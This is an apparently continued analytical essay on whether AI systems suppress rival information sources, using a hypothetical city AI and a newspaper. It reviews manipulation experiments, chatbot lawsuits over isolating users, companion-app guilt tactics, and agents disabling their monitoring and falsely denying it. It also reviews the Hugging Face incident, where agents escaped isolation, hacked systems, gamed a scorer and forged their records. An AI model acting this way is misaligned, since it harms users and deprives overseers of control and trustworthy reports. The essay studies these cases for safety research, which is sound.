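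In a limited setting, this supports the first two premises of the argument for removal. The models' success depended on users' opinions of them, and they learned to influence those opinions. But they did not have to cut anyone off from other sources, because they could concentrate on people who were already easy to mislead. An AI that can do this has less reason to close a newspaper, since most of the newspaper's readers are not its targets.

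Manipulating only the vulnerable 2% also makes the newspaper less useful as a safeguard. If a reporter asked 50 randomly chosen residents to try the AI's helpline, there would be about a 36% chance that none of them were in that group, and the helpline would look honest. If one or two were, their complaints might look like isolated mistakes. A residents' association that collected complaints from the whole city would be more likely to notice a pattern. So pooled complaints might be a greater threat to an AI that manipulates selectively than any single investigation.

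The main weakness of this experiment is that its users were simulated. Real people may be harder to identify or may notice what the model is doing. They can also warn each other, which the model never encountered while learning its tactics because the simulated users were separate.

Researchers have also simulated recommender systems, which can have a similar incentive to change users' opinions. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, cite a simulation from the University of California, Berkeley, in which some kinds of recommender changed users' preferences in ways that would not have happened naturally. They add that it remains unclear whether this happens in practice. Other sites could lose readers this way without being removed or captured, because users could still visit them but might lose interest in doing so.

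### People who ask fewer people

Experiments with people have begun to measure this kind of loss. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to an AI about their personal relationships on five consecutive days. One group used an ordinary model, and the other two used a model personalised through either memory or a survey. Afterwards, the ordinary and memory groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The survey group felt about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before.

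The experiment did not require the model to discourage anyone from asking a friend. If the effect is real, a rival source can lose its audience without any person or AI intending it, which is closer to the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* than to what Montesinos did. However, participants only reported how comfortable they felt, and someone who feels less comfortable asking a sister may still ask her. All three groups also used an AI, so comparing them shows the effect of personalisation, not of AI advice in general. It is unclear why a survey would protect people from this effect when memory did not.

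After the first session, both personalised groups reported taking less of the model's advice than the ordinary group, perhaps because they found it intrusive for a stranger to know so much about them. The gap had narrowed considerably by the last session, a change that an experiment with a single conversation would have missed.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Participants gave advice on a dilemma before and after discussing it with a model, then on a new dilemma without one. Any two texts about the same dilemma will share some words, so to check whether participants had picked up ideas from the model, the researchers compared their advice with the model's messages to them and with its messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The advice was closer, in both wording and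 meaning, to the messages that participants had received themselves.

A temporary shift could still help the city's AI, which needs residents to hold an opinion only until they vote. The effect could fade by itself or because people hear the other side. To find out which, researchers could let an AI persuade people, then give a randomly chosen half of them independent newspaper coverage of the same subject. The AI would have a reason to keep people away from the coverage if it reversed most of the effect, but not if it made no difference.

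AI can also influence people who have other sources of information. Burtell and Woodside describe how Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate in private. Cicero came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who could discuss its promises with each other. It won partly by predicting what they intended to do and fitting its messages to that. Its skill at the game also helped, so the result doesn't measure persuasion alone.

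People may not notice that they lack information. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees, making 186 deals in a week. Employees with weaker models got worse deals than those with stronger ones and did not notice, though they might have if someone had published the prices.

### Calculation, habit or role

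If an AI in an experiment took a newspaper offline, it might have worked out that this would help it achieve its goal. It might instead have a habit of clearing obstacles because training had rewarded that. Or it might have been acting as a character the prompt suggested, such as a ruthless mayor's fixer. The behavior would be evidence for instrumental convergence only in the first case.

Older results often fit more than one of these explanations. *PAVE* describes the MACHIAVELLI benchmark from 2023, in which agents played 134 text adventures and deceived, harmed and sought power whenever that increased their reward. An agent trained on those rewards could have learned this behavior as a habit, without planning. A language model could also have been following the conventions of a story about intrigue.

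Taylor warns about models that seek power without a good reason. He traces this tendency to reinforcement learning and to persona selection, the process by which a model comes to act as one of the many characters it could play. He expects such models to cause harm earlier than rational power-seeking AIs, because a rational AI would wait until it had a realistic chance of success.

This is plausible, and it weakens the comforting argument from the economic models that an AI will leave newspapers alone as long as removing them would hinder its goals more than help them. That argument holds only if the AI compares these effects and judges them roughly correctly. But an AI that acts too early is also more likely to fail in public, which would give people a warning they would not get from an AI that waited.

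A good experiment would change one thing at a time, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, and would include a newspaper that the AI could close. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change to the experiment | Calculation | Habit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the newspaper no longer helps the goal | Closures stop | Closures continue | Little change |
| The newspaper now helps the goal | The AI protects it | Closures continue | Little change |
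| Same incentives, but the prompt suggests a different character | Little change | Little change | Closures rise or fall |
| Same prompt and incentives, but different earlier training | Little change if the AI reasons equally well | Closures rise or fall | May change if training favours another character |

The second row is especially useful because a model that closes any newspaper and a model that closes only hostile ones behave differently only when a newspaper supports them.

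Researchers would also need to ask the model beforehand what would happen if it closed the newspaper. If it wrongly predicts that it would win more approvals, a closure could be the result of a miscalculation. If it correctly predicts that it would lose approvals and closes the newspaper anyway, it is more likely to be following a habit or playing a role. The question might influence the model, so researchers should put it to a separate copy. The model's stated prediction may also differ from whatever drives its behaviour, so this check is weaker than changing the incentives.

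The most direct evidence about habits would come from training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several models. Researchers could use this method to test whether a tendency to silence critics grows because training rewards it directly or because it comes with another trait, such as persistence.

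To test the claim about almost any goal, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with AIs that had many different goals, such as obtaining approvals, zinc or digits of pi. If the behaviour is as rare as in *Instrumental Choices*, this would take many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between closure rates of 2% and 8% requires about 200 runs of each version, and more if runs of the same model tend to turn out alike. Twenty goals with two versions each would need about 8,000 runs, which is well within reach of a laboratory that can collect nearly half a million answers, as Martorell and colleagues did.

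Designers can act before the answer is known. Taylor recommends more attention to "option control", which concerns what an AI can do rather than what it wants. An AI with no access to the newspaper's website can't take it offline, whether from calculation, habit or a role. But an AI that runs a city may need access to many systems the newspaper relies on, including its electricity.

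## What deployed AI systems have done

People already ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a relative or a doctor, and AI agents work on computers that also run the software monitoring them. Unlike the models in most experiments, these systems affect real people and real records. But nobody controls the conditions, so we can often see that people lost a source of information but can't tell whether a goal of the AI explains the loss.

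### Chatbots and the people close to their users

The most serious claims come from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had advised him against confiding in his mother and told him it knew him better than his brother did. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts could both be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still discourage a user from confiding in his family.

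In November 2025 users and families filed seven more suits against OpenAI. *ChatGPT told them they were special* (Rebecca Bellan, TechCrunch, 2025) describes at least three in which the chatbot had explicitly encouraged someone to cut off loved ones. These are allegations, and lawyers chose the quotations from very long conversations. Even if every quotation is fair, a handful of cases that ended badly can't show how often this happens.

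A study of ordinary use gives a better idea of the rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was substantially higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed definitive moral judgements on people who weren't there, or wrote entire personal messages that users appear to have sent unchanged. Someone who reads in a chatbot's reply that her sister is manipulating her has less reason to phone her sister. But the study measured the potential for harm, not whether anyone stopped phoning.

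A rate per conversation also doesn't show how severe conversations are spread across users. Suppose the true rate were one in 2,000. If every conversation carried the same risk, about 42% of people who had three conversations a day would have at least one severe conversation within a year, and most of those would have only one. If the severe conversations were instead concentrated among a few users, those users might have one every evening. The second pattern seems much more likely to cut someone off from their family.

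Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This is worrying because developers can train models on ratings, and the models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated ratings learned to manipulate people. A chatbot could learn to side with its user against relatives because users like it, even if the relatives don't threaten any goal it has. Conversations with potential for disempowerment also became more common over time, although this could be partly because people brought more personal questions to Claude.

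Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more obvious commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 replies from six popular apps to users who said goodbye. Around 40% of the replies used a tactic such as making users feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with about 3,300 adults, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. One wellness app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion apps don't have to use them.

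These replies delay people by a few minutes, which isn't the same as turning them against their friends. The cause of the replies is also unclear. The company may have instructed the model to reply this way or trained it on how long people stay, or the model may be imitating clingy partners in fiction. Of these explanations, only training on how long people stay could give the chatbot itself a goal that friends get in the way of, and only some forms of that training would.

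There is also evidence that chatbots help lonely people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion app reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Far more of them reported that it had stimulated their relationships with people than that it had displaced them. (Students who felt worse off may have stopped using the app, in which case the survey would have missed them.)

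A longer experiment was less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

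The evidence is consistent with most users keeping their relationships, some gaining confidence with other people, and a small number probably losing contact with someone who could have helped them. All of this could happen without the chatbot having a goal of isolating users. Researchers could look for such a goal by checking whether a chatbot discourages contact more when a relative would contradict it than when the relative would agree with it. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

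### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Software that monitors an AI agent is a small-scale rival source of information. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases of its own agents interfering with such software (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

On 3 October, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent migrating a program removed its monitoring so that the program would match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both interpreted routine coding instructions as permission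 to weaken them.

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

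In these cases, an AI did remove a source of information about itself. The details fit zealous instruction-following fairly well. An agent trying to match a reference version might have deleted any component that the reference lacked, whether or not it was a monitor. The false denial fits less well, but models also make false reports about matters unrelated to oversight. In *Instrumental Choices*, for example, a model described an unauthorised transfer as approved.

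A simple experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask agents to migrate many programs, half with an extra monitor and half with some other extra component of similar size. An over-literal agent would delete both about equally often, while an agent that tended to evade monitoring would delete the monitor more often. The evidence of evasion would be stronger still if the agent deleted the monitor mainly when it had done something the monitor would report. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

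*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the research organisation METR, had listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. The catalogue includes only misbehaviour, so it can't show how rare such cases are among all the tasks agents carry out.

The number of known incidents also depends on what companies find and publish. In September 2026, OpenAI released its first six reports under a new disclosure framework, which Forlini (2026) covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) followed a month later. OpenAI had rated two of those four as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Engadget's *OpenAI responds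 after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that it had considered a further case, involving a wiki, similar to misbehaviour it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such things. A company that reports no incidents may therefore have well-behaved agents, poor monitoring or a narrow definition of an incident.

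### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had not deployed these agents to customers, but they did damage outside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

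Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had in effect built their own social structure, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

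Each agent had to retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This fits the laboratory result that models break rules most often when they can't succeed by the official procedure.

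The agents soon found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, so an accurate record was a rival source of information for them.

At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. In about 7% of the records, an agent had made one action look like another. Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but the investigators found no case where this worked. Forging a record is a form of capture and deleting it is a form of removal, and the agents had reason to try both. They thought the scorer wanted to see a legitimate solution, which a blank record could not provide, and an agent that had already recorded its cheating needed to get rid of that entry.

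This is the clearest real example of AI agents trying to control a source of information because it seemed to threaten their goal. But the agents misjudged the threat. The scorer that OpenAI actually used did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An AI may therefore try to control a source that poses no threat to it.

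When the agents reasoned about their records, they thought almost entirely about the automated scorer and very rarely about people, but the investigators had to rely on the same records. In the city, an AI that falsified safety data to pass an automatic inspection would also mislead any reporter who later asked for the data, even if the AI had never thought about reporters.

The investigators also depended on AI to read the evidence. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed many errors but no deliberate lies, and say they can't rule out that the model misled them. They could not have covered so much material in the time without it, but relying on it made their investigation less independent.

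Human conspiracies often fail because someone talks, as Montesinos's did. Some of OpenAI's agents did object, and a few left the message board after recognising the activity as unethical. When one agent proposed using a hacked system to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access, another vetoed the idea, partly because the owner probably wouldn't want to be contacted. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Designers could solve the second problem by giving agents somewhere to report, though these agents might still not have used it.

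### Cheating, convergence or both

Commentators disagreed about whether the attack was an example of instrumental convergence. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, a blog post from before the August reports, ndurner argued that it was reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the designers did not intend. On this view, OpenAI set the goal, supplied the tools and weakened the safeguards, and the models took a forbidden route to the goal. ndurner cites the researcher Herbie Bradley's point that reward hacking does not imply convergence, and adds that the models showed no sign of preserving themselves, resisting correction or acquiring resources.

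Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), also blames people. According to VUB's account of her argument, she points to serious technical blunders and calls for a better reward function. She also objects that anthropomorphism (talking about the system as if it were human) shields those blunders from scrutiny.

In a related case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, rebuilt its safeguards, and tried to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, takes the opposite view of this case, describing models that get around their restrictions to finish a task as using "early forms of instrumental convergence".

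The August reports give strong evidence that the Hugging Face agents sought resources. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues used AI to identify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

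| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Some agents did not put self-preservation first. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing their task, because the results might help others. One agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but did so after other agents urged it to. An agent that cared only about passing its own task would usually have refused, although several of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, some of those still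 running noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait.

The agents were reward hacking, as ndurner says, but that doesn't rule out instrumental convergence. An agent can cheat to get a high score and collect credentials because they help it cheat.

The attack is still weak evidence for convergence because nearly all of these agents, despite their different tasks, were trying to pass the same test and treated the same scorer as an obstacle. To support the thesis, agents with very different final goals would have to seek the same credentials or tamper with the same kind of record. The dispute also gives some support to Arepo's complaint that the concept is vague, since both sides could agree on everything the agents did and still disagree about what to call it.

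OpenAI also found in later tests that giving a model the instructions and software it normally has in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A strong, stable drive to acquire resources would presumably be harder to reduce by changing the setting. But even with a reduction that large, some agents could still compromise infrastructure when a company runs tens of thousands at once, and the reduction may not hold for more capable models.

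### Sources that lose their readers

An AI can also weaken a rival source by answering people's questions before they visit it. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears*, studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. Google disputed the method. One weakness of the comparison is that summaries appear more often for certain kinds of question, including some for which people might not have clicked on a result anyway.

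Figures from the websites themselves also show a fall in visits. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers and the popularity of social media. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits to news sites from Google search fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, since search engines and reading habits change for other reasons too.

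*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compares activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Stack Overflow is a community as well as a source of information, because its answers come from volunteers, who have less reason to visit when fewer people ask questions.

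The AI's goals don't explain these losses. A model that summarises an article gains nothing if the publisher goes bankrupt, and a later version may be worse off because it has less to learn from. In the city, the AI's helpline might answer every question about the tram using the newspaper's stories, until so few residents bought the paper that it closed. The AI would not have been trying to close the paper, and it would also have lost the reporter who finds mine shafts. This is much closer to what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes than to the argument from resources.

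In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) explain why the market may not correct this. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Producers can earn a living only if something slows the copying, such as copyright or the effort of finding and extracting what one needs from a long article. Vincent et al. expect AI to remove much of that effort. The organisations best placed to gather and process information would then capture most of its value, and everyone else would have little reason to produce information.

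AI companies need new information but might not pay for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a newspaper costs 30 points a year to run, and its reporting is worth 20 points a year to each of three AI companies. Keeping the newspaper open is worthwhile, because together the companies gain 60 points. But no company would pay 30 points for something worth 20 to it, and each would prefer the other two to pay.

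A single company serving the whole market would gain all 60 points, so it would willingly give up the 30. It would have something like the encompassing interest of Olson's stationary bandit. In this example, the newspaper would survive because it would get the money it lacks when AI companies compete. But its only customer could threaten to stop paying whenever it disliked a story, which would expose the newspaper to capture.

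Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining as a solution. Journalists, researchers and other producers would form coalitions, and trusted organisations would negotiate for them with AI companies. These organisations could bargain over payment, how companies may use the information, and what companies must report in return. In the example, a coalition that could withhold the reporting from all three companies might get 10 points from each, which would cover the newspaper's costs without making it depend on any one company.

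The proposal faces the problem Olson described, because each newspaper is tempted to make its own deal while the others hold out. Coalitions of competitors may also break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify or widen what the law allows. They think regulation alone would be too slow and too exposed to the political influence of AI companies. They also argue that large technology companies should welcome bargaining, because it would keep their products supplied with varied, high-quality information. That is true of the companies as a group, but each would do better if only its rivals paid.

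Payment would keep reporters employed but would not bring back their readers. A newspaper that sells all its stories to AI companies reaches the public only through AI systems that select what to pass on. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) anticipate AI agents that work as journalists, teachers and archivists. An AI archivist could reorganise stored knowledge and so affect what people can still find and understand. The paper also cites an estimate that AI already writes all or part of about 9% of American news articles, so some of the sources people might use to check an AI are written at least partly by AI.

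They recommend technical records of where information came from and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. A city might apply the idea by funding a newsroom whose reporters gather facts without AI and publish directly to residents. The city's AI would have to not interfere with that newsroom, even when its own helpline gave faster answers, and residents would have to keep reading the newsroom's reporting.
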